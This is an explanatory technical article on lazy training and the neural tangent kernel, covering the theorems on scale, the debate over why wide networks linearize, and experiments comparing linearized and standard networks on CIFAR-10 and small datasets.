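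With the mean-field scaling, α(m) = 1/m, κ is about 1 whether the network has ten thousand neurons or a million, and very wide two-layer networks can still learn features. The initial gradient is tiny, of order 1/√m, but a larger learning rate compensates for this. Neither the ratio ‖Dh‖²/‖D²h‖ nor κ depends on the units used to measure distance in parameter space.

Scales between these two are lazy only in the limit, and convergence may be very slow. With α(m) = m^(−0.9), for instance, κ tends to zero, but the estimate is still about 0.4 at m = 10,000.

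Other groups soon found the same dependence on scale. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, started from the mean-field description, which represents the neurons as a distribution that evolves over time, and recovered kernel regression in a short-time limit. For a suitable scaling of the initial weights, they found kernel behaviour early in training and mean-field behaviour over longer times. On this account, a network is lazy if it fits its labels before the early phase ends. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed how the scale of the initial weights moves homogeneous multilayer models between the kernel regime and a "rich" one, and analysed this transition in full for a family of simple linear networks. They also considered the role of width.

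### The four theorems

The 2019 paper backs the rule of thumb with four theorems about gradient flow. They all assume that h has a derivative that changes at a bounded rate, at least locally, and that the loss R, as a function of the outputs, has a gradient with the same property. The objective is

F_α(w) = R(αh(w))/α²

Dividing by α² does not change the minimizers. It only keeps the rate at which the outputs change bounded as α grows.

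Theorem 2.2, the most general, assumes that h(w₀) = 0 and covers training up to a fixed time T. It holds even if the loss is not convex and the parameters do not outnumber the examples. During training, the parameters move by at most order 1/α. The outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearized model's outputs, and the two models' parameters stay within order 1/α² of each other. The toy model has the same rates. When α increases from 10 to 100, the distance each weight moves falls tenfold, from 0.049 to 0.005, and its distance from the linearized solution falls a hundredfold, from 0.0012 to 0.000012.

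The proof is short. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇F_α‖², so the integral of ‖∇F_α‖² over time cannot exceed the initial loss, which is R(0)/α². The length of the path is the integral of ‖∇F_α‖ itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

distance moved ≤ √T · √(R(0)/α²) = √(T·R(0))/α

If the parameters move by order 1/α, so does the tangent kernel. Now let Δ be the gap between the outputs of the real and linearized models. It starts at zero and grows for two reasons: the kernels differ slightly, and a gap that already exists feeds on itself. In symbols, Δ' ≤ C₁/α + C₂Δ, for constants that don't depend on α. Solving this gives

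Δ(T) ≤ (C₁/(αC₂)) · (e^(C₂T) − 1)

which goes to zero as α grows, for any fixed T. The exponential is a serious weakness, though. Doubling the training time can require squaring the scale.

For the square loss, Theorem 2.3 removes the exponential. It measures training time in K, roughly the number of gradient steps of a sensible size, and bounds the gap between the two models' outputs as a fraction of the initial error:

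relative gap ≤ (K²/α) · ‖αh(w₀) − y*‖ · Lip(Dh)/Lip(h)²

Here Lip(h) and Lip(Dh) bound how fast h and its derivative change within some ball around w₀, and α must be large enough to keep the parameters inside that ball. Apart from K², the right-hand side is κ with these two constants in place of the norms at w₀. The theorem makes the rule of thumb precise, but only for short runs, because after 10,000 steps the bound is informative only if κ is below 10⁻⁸.

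Theorem 2.4 covers unlimited time under two more assumptions. First, the smallest singular value of Dh(w₀), σ, must be positive, meaning that the tangent kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue. This requires at least as many parameters as outputs to fit. Second, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some parabola. Then, if the initial output is small enough and α exceeds a threshold, the outputs converge to the labels exponentially fast. If the initial output is exactly zero, the model also stays close to the linearized model for all time, with a gap of order 1/α in the outputs and (log α)/α² in the parameters.

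The proof follows Du, Zhai and colleagues' argument but uses scale in place of width. The parameters travel a total distance proportional to 1/α, so a large α keeps them within σ/(2·Lip(Dh)) of their starting point, where the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above σ²/4.

The threshold is demanding. For a centred model with square loss it amounts to requiring

κ < (σ/‖Dh(w₀)‖)³ / 32

with Lip(Dh) in place of ‖D²h‖. In the toy model the two singular values are the same number, so the condition is α > 16, although the model reaches its target at α = 1 as well. Real kernels are badly conditioned. If the smallest eigenvalue of **K** is a thousandth of the largest, κ has to be below about one in a million, and a centred two-layer network with 1/√m scaling would need something like 10¹² neurons (ignoring constants) to get there. As with the widths in the earlier proofs, this is a sufficient condition,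 and laziness may well set in far sooner.

An appendix to the paper extends the comparison to new inputs. If the two models' parameters differ by at most order (log α)/α², their predictions differ by at most about (log α)/α on any input where the model's derivatives are bounded. A lazy network therefore generalizes like its linearization.

The strong convexity assumption excludes the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained with. This loss turns the outputs into class probabilities with the softmax function and penalizes any probability below 1 for the correct class. No finite output gives a probability of exactly 1, so the outputs keep growing and the parameters eventually leave the lazy region. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that a wide network stays close to its linearization under cross-entropy if either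 training also penalizes distance from the initial parameters or the target gives every class some positive probability, as in the common practice of label smoothing. For plain cross-entropy, Theorem 2.2 still applies, but only up to a fixed time.

### Getting stuck with too few parameters

Theorem 2.5 drops the requirement that the model can fit everything. It assumes that h(w₀) = 0, that the loss is strongly convex, and that the rank of Dh (the number of independent directions in which the outputs can move) is constant near w₀. A random start satisfies the rank condition with probability 1 if the weights' distribution has a density. For large enough α, gradient flow then converges exponentially fast to a local minimum of F_α, which may not be global.

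Near w₀, the outputs the model can produce form a nearly flat surface through the origin, and lazy training finds the point on that surface closest to the labels. If the surface has fewer dimensions than the space of outputs, the labels will usually lie off it. Parameters far from w₀ might fit the labels much better, but lazy training stays too close to w₀ to reach them.

A model with one parameter and two outputs illustrates this. Let h(w) = (sin w, sin 2w). As w varies, the outputs trace a figure eight that passes through the origin in the direction (1, 2) at w = 0 and in the direction (−1, 2) at w = π. Suppose the labels are (−1, 2), the outputs are scaled by α = 100, and training starts at w = 0 with the square loss R. The best point on the line through the origin and (1, 2) is (0.6, 1.2), so training stops near w = 0.006 with a loss of 1.6, although the loss at w = π + 0.01 is below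 10⁻⁸.

Chizat and Bach point out that the under-parameterized case covers the expected loss over all the inputs a source might produce, because any finite network has too few parameters for infinitely many inputs. A lazy network that fits its training set perfectly can therefore still be stuck at a suboptimal expected loss. Adding neurons helps if the limiting kernel is flexible enough to represent any function, but they suspected that the improvement might be "unreasonably slow".

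### Does scale explain why wide networks are lazy?

All four theorems concern what happens when α is large. None shows that a large α made the networks in the 2018 proofs lazy, as a NeurIPS reviewer of Chizat and colleagues' paper noticed. The reviewer agreed that scaling can cause laziness, but asked whether it follows that scaling causes the laziness of over-parameterized networks. The same reviewer wanted a comparison between wide networks that are lazy and small networks made lazy by a large α. Another reviewer liked the idea of an implicit scale but found the paper technically weak.

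In *Response to reviewers for the paper*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called the 1/√m factor in the earlier proofs an implicit and "degenerate" choice. They wrote that over-parameterization has nothing to do with laziness if the factor is 1/m instead. They added an experiment in which a much wider image classifier also did badly when lazy. They largely accepted the criticism that the paper was technically weak, saying that its results, apart from Theorem 2.5, are "almost elementary" once one has isolated the notion of scale, but they considered this a strength.

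The first reviewer was satisfied and raised the score from 5 to 6. Another raised it from 6 to 7. The reviewer who had found the paper technically weak stayed at 6, still unconvinced that it was significant. The area chair accepted the paper as a poster, remarking that its models were still far from those used in practice.

The reply answers the reviewer for two-layer networks, because one can vary their width and scale separately. Width is neither necessary nor sufficient for laziness, since a two-parameter model with a large α is lazy and a million-neuron network with 1/m scaling need not be. But if one keeps the 1/√m factor and the usual random initialization, as the 2018 proofs do, only the width can vary, and increasing it makes the network lazy.

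Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, built a rival explanation on that last case. They split κ into two factors:

A = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ and B = ‖D²h(w₀)‖/‖Dh(w₀)‖²

Scaling up a centred model by a factor α does not change B. It is equivalent to keeping the model and dividing the labels by α, which brings the labels close to the starting output and so makes A small. The networks that Jacot and colleagues studied start with outputs of order 1 and train on ordinary labels, so A stays of order 1. They must therefore be lazy because B is small.

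Liu and colleagues then showed why B is small. Their simplest example is a network with one input, one hidden layer, a smooth non-linearity, fixed output weights of ±1 and a factor of 1/√m in front. Each neuron has its own weight, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is diagonal, and each entry is at most a constant divided by √m. The squared norm of the gradient is an average over m neurons and stays of order 1. As the width grows, the curvature vanishes but the gradient does not, so the network becomes a linear function of its weights. They proved the same for deep networks with a linear last layer, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Up to logarithmic factors, the Hessian's norm is of order 1/√m everywhere within any fixed distance of the starting weights. On this account, the linearity is a property of the network and does not depend on the loss or the training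 algorithm.

They also corrected the common description of lazy training as training in which the weights barely move. With 1/√m scaling and 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01, but the total distance is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01², which is 1. This distance has to stay of order 1 at any width, because the outputs must change by a fixed amount and the gradient is bounded. The linearization error depends on the total distance, so tiny individual movements can't explain why the error vanishes.

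For two-layer networks, the two accounts rest on the same calculation. The block structure that kept ‖D²h‖ of order α(m) in Chizat and colleagues' estimate is Liu and colleagues' diagonal Hessian, and the term 1/(m·α(m)) is their B. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two-layer analysis in the earlier paper does not rely on rescaling. Their objection applies to the simpler case of increasing α on a fixed model. It is fair there, because increasing α is a different way to make κ small and leads to a different solution from training on the original labels.

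Liu and colleagues' stronger claim, that the transition to linearity is not due to a choice of scaling, fails when the scaling changes from 1/√m to 1/m. The Hessian then shrinks even faster, like 1/m, and the network still becomes linear within any fixed distance of its initial weights. But its gradient shrinks to order 1/√m, so the weights must move a distance of order √m to fit the labels. The linearization error is on the order of the Hessian's norm times the squared distance, or (1/m) × m, which does not vanish. Liu and colleagues also check other parameterizations, such as moving the 1/√m factors into the initial weights, but these only change the units of the weights and leave the initial outputs the same, so they don't test the mean-field case. The vanishing Hessian makes standard wide networks lazy, but only because of their scale.

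One NeurIPS reviewer of *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) praised the contrast with lazy training but wanted an explanation of why it was significant. Another thought the paper mostly summarized earlier work on the tangent kernel.

### Wide networks with a changing kernel

Liu and colleagues' more lasting contribution may be their examples of wide networks whose kernel changes during training. One example applies a non-linear function ψ to the output of a wide network f. By the chain rule, the diagonal entries of the tangent kernel of ψ(f) are those of f multiplied by ψ'(f)². Because f has to change during training, this factor changes too, even at infinite width and with the same small movements of each weight. A narrow layer in the middle of an otherwise wide network also makes the kernel change, because it prevents the Hessian from vanishing.

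They tested both on 60 artificial data points in three classes. As the width grew from 30 to a million, the kernel of a network with a linear output changed less and less, but with a softmax on the output it changed substantially at every width. They also varied a narrow layer from 3 to 1,000 neurons in a network whose other hidden layers had 10,000. The relative change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

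These examples count against the idea that small weight movements suffice for laziness, but not against κ, which depends on the curvature and is of order 1 for a wide network with a non-linear output. The softmax example also depends on whether the softmax is considered part of the network or part of the loss. Plenk and colleagues treat it as part of the loss and linearize only the outputs that go into it. Under their conditions, applying the softmax to the linearized outputs approximates the real network's probabilities, with an error that shrinks like 1/√width up to logarithmic factors.

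Liu and colleagues proved that if the slope of ψ stays away from zero, gradient descent still brings a wide enough network with the non-linear output to zero training loss exponentially fast. The proof requires the kernel's eigenvalues to stay away from zero along the training path, a much weaker condition than a constant kernel. Lazy training is therefore only one way to guarantee convergence, so a convergence theorem doesn't by itself imply that the network was lazy.

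The calculation is harder for deeper networks, and Chizat and Bach left it out of their 2018 estimate. In the published paper, Chizat and colleagues conceded that networks with standard random weights become lazy as all their layers widen, but they disputed that this limit describes the networks that perform well.

The designer of a residual network with L layers must also choose a scale, the factor that multiplies every layer's correction. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes a recent result by Chizat for factors larger than order 1/L but smaller than order 1/√L. As the network gets deeper, each layer's parameters move less and less, and each layer becomes linear in its own parameters. Chizat calls this the "lazy-ODE" regime, after the ordinary differential equation that describes the limit. Unlike in the usual tangent-kernel regime, the features can still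 change. The paper cites conflicting evidence on which factor works better in practice, with a 2020 study finding slightly better performance with 1/√L and a 2025 study favouring 1/L.

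## 2019: lazy training tested on synthetic data and CIFAR-10

The theorems show that a lazy network makes nearly the same predictions as its linearization. The accuracy of those predictions depends on the task, so testing it requires experiments. Chizat and Bach ran experiments on synthetic data in 2018, and the 2019 version with Oyallon added image classifiers.

### Learning from a three-neuron teacher

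In the artificial task, a "teacher", a two-layer ReLU network with three hidden neurons and random weights, labels random points on the unit sphere. A "student" with the same architecture but more neurons trains on these labels with the square loss. The student could match the teacher exactly if some of its neurons pointed in the teacher's three directions and the rest cancelled out.

The student's initial weights come from a normal distribution with variance τ². Because the network is 2-homogeneous, raising τ from 0.1 to 2 has the same effect as multiplying α by 400. In most of these experiments, the doubling trick also made the student's initial output zero.

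Chizat and colleagues trained 20 neurons on 15 two-dimensional examples and drew each neuron's path in the plane. The neurons aligned with the teacher's directions when τ was small, but barely moved when τ was large, and the student then fitted its examples through many small adjustments. The training loss came close to zero both times, so one cannot tell from the loss that the two students had learned different things. The same contrast appeared with 200 neurons and 200 examples.

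The main test used 100 input dimensions, 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, with ten runs for each value of τ. Test loss rose with τ and then levelled off. According to the 2018 note, the loss at the plateau is exactly that of the corresponding kernel method.

The kernel method struggles here because the kinks in a linearized student's neurons stay where they started, so its output can have breaks only along those initial planes. The doubling trick leaves 25 distinct planes among 50 neurons. Random directions in 100 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so even the closest of the student's 25 directions is typically nearly 80 degrees from any given teacher neuron. The linearized student still has 2,500 independent features, enough to fit 1,000 labels, but it fits them with breaks in the wrong places. A student outside the lazy regime can rotate its neurons until their kinks line up with the teacher's.

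The students with large τ still had high test error when Chizat and colleagues took the lowest value reached at any point during training. They checked this because the lazy students might have trained for too long. Kernel regression that runs to convergence fits every part of the labels, including the parts along eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues, which require large coefficients and can make predictions erratic between the training points. These parts are fitted last, so stopping early leaves them out. Early stopping is therefore a standard form of regularization (a restraint on how closely a model follows its data) for kernel methods. Taking the lowest test error favors the students, since nobody can use the test error to decide when to stop in practice.

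In another experiment, the student trained on 200 fresh inputs at every step instead of a fixed training set, so it had nothing to overfit. It again had 50 neurons and 100 input dimensions. It still did well for small τ. For large τ it settled at a high loss, which is consistent with Theorem 2.5 for a model with too few parameters to fit everything. For intermediate τ, the loss was still falling slowly when the runs ended, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where the bad solutions begin.

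The last synthetic test varied the width m up to about a thousand neurons and averaged the results over five runs. With a factor of 1/√m in front of the network, the test loss increased as the width grew, while with 1/m it stayed fairly close to zero. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the choice of scale, rather than width itself, makes the test loss worse.

The comparison is partly confounded, though, because these students' initial outputs were not zero. With the 1/√m factor, a wide student starts as a random function whose size does not shrink with width. Lazy training cancels that function at the training points but only partly elsewhere, so some of the extra test loss may come from the initial function. With 1/m, the initial output shrinks as the network widens. The experiment that varied τ doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

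A three-neuron teacher is also about as favourable to feature learning as a task can be. The labels depend on only three directions in a hundred-dimensional input space, and the main difficulty is finding them. If the labels were a linear function of the input, the kernel method would do well, as the bound of Arora and colleagues shows. The synthetic results establish that lazy training can perform much worse than feature learning, but not how often it does so on real data.

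### VGG-11 from α = 1 to α = 10⁷

In 2018 Chizat and Bach already had two reasons to doubt that practical networks are lazy. The networks' weights move quite a lot during training, and the first layer of an image network tends to develop Gabor-like filters, striped patterns that pick out edges, even though it starts from random weights. The 2019 experiment tested this doubt more directly by taking an ordinary image classifier and gradually making it lazy.

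The classifier was VGG-11, a widely used convolutional network, and the data were CIFAR-10. Chizat and colleagues subtracted the network's initial output to centre it, multiplied the result by α, and trained it with the square loss divided by α². They tried every power of ten from α = 1, the standard setting, to α = 10⁷. The rest of the recipe was conventional:

- stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and batches of 128 images
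- standard data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images
- an initial learning rate of 1, which gave the best test accuracy at every α among values between 0.001 and 1,000
- 70 epochs, or passes through the training set
- no batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, because they wanted results that were easy to interpret

VGG-11's accuracy dropped significantly as α grew and then reached a plateau. If standard training, at α = 1, were already lazy, raising α would have changed almost nothing, since the network would follow its linearization either way. So VGG-11 was not lazy at α = 1, and what its linearization can achieve in 70 epochs does not explain its accuracy. This conclusion holds whatever caused the drop.

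To check that large α linearized the network, Chizat and colleagues measured the "stability of activations". For each ReLU layer, they computed the share of pairs of a neuron and a test image in which the neuron's weighted sum had the same sign after training as at initialization. They reported the average over the ReLU layers. At 100 per cent, every neuron is on for the same test images as before training.

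They call stability values close to 100 per cent "strong indicators of an effective linearization", which is about right, but high stability does not prove that a model is linearized. For example, the single neuron u·max(vx, 0) never switches when it trains at α = 1, so its stability is 100 per cent, yet its tangent kernel doubles. Even when no neuron switches, a network's output can depend on products of weights from different layers, and these products are not linear in the parameters. Linearization is also expected in the runs at very large α, independently of stability, because κ shrinks like 1/α in a centred model.

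Chizat and Bach noted in 2018 that all the information from lazy training lies in "the small bits of w". Computers commonly store weights with about seven significant digits, so rounding errors could in principle spoil the training at α = 10⁷. The plateau counts against this explanation, since rounding errors should get worse with each further tenfold increase in α.

### Widened networks

Chizat and colleagues added a wider classifier for the NeurIPS reviewers, a VGG-11 with 8 times as many channels in each layer and so roughly 64 times as many parameters. They also widened ResNet-18, a residual network, by a factor of 7. Hardware limits kept them from testing wider networks.

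For each architecture, they trained a standard version and a linearized one with α = 10⁷, and confirmed that the average stability of activations in the linearized runs was 100 per cent. They tuned the two versions separately, with initial learning rates of 0.01 for the standard networks and 1 for the linearized ones. They also multiplied the initial weights by 1.2 for ResNet-18 and 1.3 for VGG-11, because this slightly improved training accuracy.

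| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, widened, linearized | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| VGG-11, widened, linearized | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Scattering transform (fixed wavelet filters) | – | 82.3 |
| Random features | – | 84.2 |
| VGG-11, widened, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-18, widened, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 |

Linearization multiplied the test error of VGG-11 by almost four and that of ResNet-18 by almost five. ResNet-18, the more accurate of the two standard networks, became the less accurate when both were linearized. The standard networks weren't unusually strong. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) gives about 93 per cent as the well-established accuracy of VGG and ResNet architectures.

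The linearized VGG-11 in the second experiment did slightly better than its unwidened counterpart in the α experiment. The gain can't be attributed to width alone, because the second experiment also used cross-entropy instead of the square loss, batches of 8 instead of 128, and larger initial weights.

The two middle rows of the table are meant to show that the linearized networks did worse than even methods that don't learn a representation. The 82.3 per cent comes from *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014). Oyallon and Mallat passed images through a cascade of wavelets, which are small wave patterns at several sizes and angles. They chose the wavelets in advance on geometric grounds, but then used the labels to select the most useful outputs before applying a Gaussian-kernel classifier, so the comparison needs some care.

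The features behind the 84.2 per cent depend even more on the data. Chizat and colleagues took the figure from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), and Recht and colleagues describe the same model in their earlier paper. The model has one layer of 256,000 filters, each a patch of 6 by 6 pixels sampled from images. The filters weren't trained, but they depend on the data, unlike the features of a linearized network.

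Oyallon later helped to measure how much this matters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021), a similar one-layer classifier reached 86.7 per cent accuracy with patches from the training images and 78.6 per cent with random noise in their place. A fairer baseline for the linearized networks would therefore score several points lower than the one in the table, though still about 17 points higher than the linearized VGG-11.

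### The low training accuracy

The experiment's weakest point is the training accuracy of the two linearized networks. A linearized network with far more parameters than labels should be able to fit its training set perfectly, but these reached only 55 and 61 per cent. They were slightly more accurate on the test images than on the training images, so the problem was incomplete training rather than overfitting.

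The accuracies in the table therefore depend both on how accurate the best predictor allowed by the frozen features is and on how close gradient descent gets to that predictor in a run of practical length. With unlimited time, gradient descent would reach it. A test accuracy of 61.7 per cent could mean that the features are poor, that the optimization is slow, or both.

Chizat and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of VGG-11's tangent kernel at initialization on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With ten outputs per image, this gave 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest (0.2 per cent) were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell off roughly like 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank.

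On this pattern the thousandth eigenvalue is roughly a thousandth of the largest, so the error along its eigenvector takes about a thousand times as long to shrink. A larger learning rate can't make up for this, because beyond a certain step size the error along the top eigenvector grows. Labels that depend on many eigenvectors with small eigenvalues will be only partly fitted after 70 epochs, however many parameters the network has.

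They repeated the calculation on 500 images of random pixels and found a similar pattern, which suggests that the poor conditioning comes from the linearized VGG-11 itself and not from anything peculiar to photographs. However, the measurement covers only 1 per cent of the training set and uses the network at its normal width, not the widened networks in the table. It makes slow optimization a very plausible cause of the low training accuracy but doesn't show how much of the shortfall slow optimization explains.

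Low training accuracy also occurs without a huge α. In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) trained linearized models directly, by computing each network's gradient features at initialization and fitting weights to them. Their linearized AlexNet, an older image network, reached a training accuracy of only 54.7 per cent on ten classes of snakes from ImageNet, and they also suspected that the features were effectively of low rank. They found it odd that linearization had lowered the accuracy of the widened VGG-11 and ResNet-18 by 28.0 and 34.3 points on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 paper, but lowered that of an AlexNet of four times the usual width by only 17.8 points on the snakes, which ought to be the harder task. They left this unexplained, but mentioned differences in method and the possibility that the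 newer architectures are much better at learning features.

*Lazy vs hasty* (2022) controlled for training speed by comparing linearized and non-linear networks at the same training loss. It used ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with the examples scored by difficulty. The non-linear networks had a lower loss on the easy examples and a higher loss on the difficult ones. When some labels were noisy, the non-linear VGG-11 began to memorize the noisy examples later than the linearized one and reached a higher test accuracy. So the two kinds of training differ in what they learn as well as how fast they learn it, but these results don't show how many of the 28 points come from each difference.

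Chizat and colleagues conceded that better-conditioned linearized networks might perform better. They cited one with a specially designed architecture that had reached 77.4 per cent accuracy without data augmentation. They left open whether variations on standard architectures and training methods could make linearized networks competitive, and said that redesigning the network or using an optimizer better suited to poor conditioning was outside the paper's scope.

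How much this weakness matters depends on the claim. The experiment refutes the claim that VGG-11 classifies images well because its training is lazy, even if slow optimization entirely explains the lazy networks' poor results. A lazy VGG-11 would optimize just as slowly, and the real one does not. The standard networks classified at least 99.4 per cent of the training images correctly. The convergence proofs guarantee an exponential rate for lazy networks, but this is of little use when the exponent is tiny, and the lazy networks in the experiment failed to fit their training data in the time available.

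The experiment gives much less support to the claim that no linearized network can classify images well, because it never showed what the linearized networks would predict once fully trained. It also tested finite-width networks made lazy by a large α, and their kernels depend on their random initial weights. An infinite-width kernel might be better, and widening a network by a factor of 8 still leaves it far from that limit.

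### The scope of the claim

In *Response to reviewers for the paper*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach wrote that the lazy regime leads to poorer performance and "thus should be avoided". They were more careful in the published paper, where they conceded that the usual random initialization makes very wide networks lazy. They added that for very large networks with more than two layers, this initialization is practically unavoidable if the weights are independent with mean zero, because other scales make the initial gradients explode or vanish.

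Chizat and colleagues claimed of wide networks that "those which exhibit good performances are far from this asymptotic behavior". The evidence is good for the two architectures they trained on CIFAR-10. For well-performing networks in general, the claim was a conjecture in 2019, based on one dataset of small photographs and a synthetic task that suits feature learning unusually well.

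## 2019 and 2020: how accurate kernel versions of networks are

Chizat and colleagues' experiments did not establish how accurate a lazy network would be after full training. With the square loss, kernel regression can determine this without gradient descent, but the kernel is hard to calculate.

### An exact kernel for convolutional networks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to calculate the exact infinite-width tangent kernel of a convolutional ReLU network. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so calculating its kernel involves comparing every position in one image with every position in another. Two CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels have about a million such pairs of positions. The algorithm computes a number for each pair from the pixel values, updates these numbers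 layer by layer with an exact formula for the effect of the ReLU, and combines them into a single measure of the images' similarity. It does this for more than a billion pairs of training images. Earlier researchers had considered the exact calculation infeasible for networks with pooling, which averages over positions, and had estimated the kernel from random finite networks instead.

Arora and colleagues also proved that if a fully-connected ReLU network is wide enough and its output starts close to zero, then with high probability its prediction on a new input is within any chosen error of the kernel's prediction. Unlike the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, this one covers finite width and unlimited training time.

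They then compared kernels with finite networks on CIFAR-10. The finite networks had 1,024 channels per layer and trained with the square loss, without data augmentation, batch normalization or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Half used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer. The other half flattened the image, giving every position its own output weights.

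| Layers | Flattened, finite (%) | Flattened, kernel (%) | Pooled, finite (%) | Pooled, kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43 per cent accuracy, about 10 points more than any earlier fixed kernel of this kind and 5.5 points less than the matching finite network. This appears to be the 77.4 per cent that Chizat and colleagues cited, and it is about 16 points above the accuracy of their linearized VGG-11.

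The kernels were more accurate than the finite networks when there were few layers, although the three-layer flattened network never fitted its training set, which favours the kernel in that comparison. Adding layers raised the accuracy of the flattened finite networks from 60 to almost 76 per cent, but the accuracy of their kernels stayed between 64 and 66 per cent, so the fixed kernel did not capture what the extra layers contributed.

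Arora and colleagues found evidence both for and against Chizat and Bach's suspicion that the kernel regime was too simple to explain deep learning. The new kernel performed well on a real image task, which counted somewhat against the suspicion. But it was still less accurate than the networks, so Arora and colleagues concluded that theory in this regime probably "cannot fully explain the success of neural networks yet".

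A smaller experiment, which matters more for the dispute about linearized networks, showed that the linearization of a network of modest width can be much less accurate than its infinite-width kernel. Arora and colleagues built kernels from the gradients of randomly initialized networks with 128 channels and used them to distinguish aeroplanes from cars. With 11 layers and no pooling, the finite-width kernel reached 87.80 per cent accuracy and the exact, infinite-width kernel reached 93.05. With pooling, the finite-width kernel reached only 56.55 per cent, barely better than guessing, while the exact one reached 95.40. At 21 layers, the finite-width kernel with pooling recovered to 90.65 per cent, for reasons they did not explain.

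### Data augmentation inside the kernel

Finite networks usually train on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Kernel regression can't easily do the same, because its matrix grows with the square of the number of examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 possible shifts if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. Including all of them would expand the training set to 51 million images and make the matrix about a million times larger.

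Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that there is a shortcut. Define a new kernel by averaging the old one over all shifts g of one image:

K_avg(x, x') = average over g of K(g(x), x')

If shifting both images together leaves K unchanged, regression with K_avg on the original images makes the same predictions as regression with K on all the shifted copies. Global average pooling produces this averaged kernel, up to a constant factor, so a pooled kernel already includes data augmentation. This augmentation is rather crude, because a large shift can leave the front of a car on the opposite side of the picture from the rest of the car.

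Li and colleagues therefore limited the shifts to c pixels in each direction. For a five-layer tangent kernel, accuracy rose from 66.55 per cent without shifts to 80.11 per cent at c = 12, then fell to 76.79 per cent with global pooling. Adding mirror images brought the best tangent kernel to 81.40 per cent.

They got a larger gain by first filtering each image with 2,048 small patches sampled at random from the training images. The tangent kernel then reached 88.36 per cent. The related Gaussian-process kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network with only its last layer trained, reached 88.92 per cent. This second score matched AlexNet's and was within one percentage point of the score of Chizat and colleagues' widened VGG-11 with standard training.

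These two figures make the tangent-kernel theory look somewhat better than it should. The patches come from the data, so the complete classifier is no longer the infinite-width limit of a randomly initialized network. Both figures are also the best in a grid of test results, with no separate set of images for choosing the settings. Still, the filters and the kernel stay fixed while the classifier fits the labels, so a method that learns no features from labels can classify CIFAR-10 far better than the linearized networks of 2019 did.

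### Small datasets

The computation required for kernel regression is less of a problem on small datasets, where the tangent kernel was a strong competitor. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on 90 datasets from the UCI repository, a standard machine learning collection. Half of the datasets had fewer than about 600 examples. The kernel of a fully-connected network, combined with a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for a wide margin between classes), averaged 81.95 per cent accuracy. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and had been the best method in an earlier comparison, averaged 81.56 per cent. The better of two sets of finite networks averaged 81.02 per cent.

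The kernel only narrowly beat random forests, doing better on 42 datasets and worse on 40. It also had more tuning than the finite networks, with 105 combinations of settings instead of 20. The comparison with finite networks is more informative. The kernel was within 5 points of them on every dataset, while random forests could differ from both by as much as 20. The kernel therefore seems to describe the behavior of fully-connected networks well on small datasets.

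They also trained on small random samples of CIFAR-10 and compared a 14-layer convolutional kernel with ResNet-34, a larger relative of ResNet-18.

| Training images | ResNet-34 (%) | 14-layer kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59 | 15.33 |
| 80 | 23.32 | 25.48 |
| 320 | 33.15 | 36.57 |
| 640 | 41.66 | 42.63 |
| 1,280 | 49.14 | 48.86 |

ResNet-34 ran with default settings, which probably don't suit such small samples, although the table gives its accuracy at the best epoch. Even so, it had caught up with the kernel by 1,280 images, a fortieth of the full training set. Arora and colleagues suspected that the kernel did better on small samples because its variance was lower, since it has no random initial weights to add noise to its predictions.

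The last tests used a few labelled photographs per class. The features came from a ResNet-50 already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and a convolutional kernel replaced the usual linear classifier on top of them. With eight positive examples per class and features from the last group of layers, the kernel raised the average precision from 79.57 to 80.42. The kernel helped, but the trained network had learned most of the useful features.

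### Which architectures do better when lazy

Chizat and colleagues had varied α for a convolutional network. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) did so more systematically, mostly with fully-connected networks. They also multiplied a centred model by α, but they varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and varied the width h as well. They trained 10 to 20 networks for each setting to average out the effect of the random initial weights.

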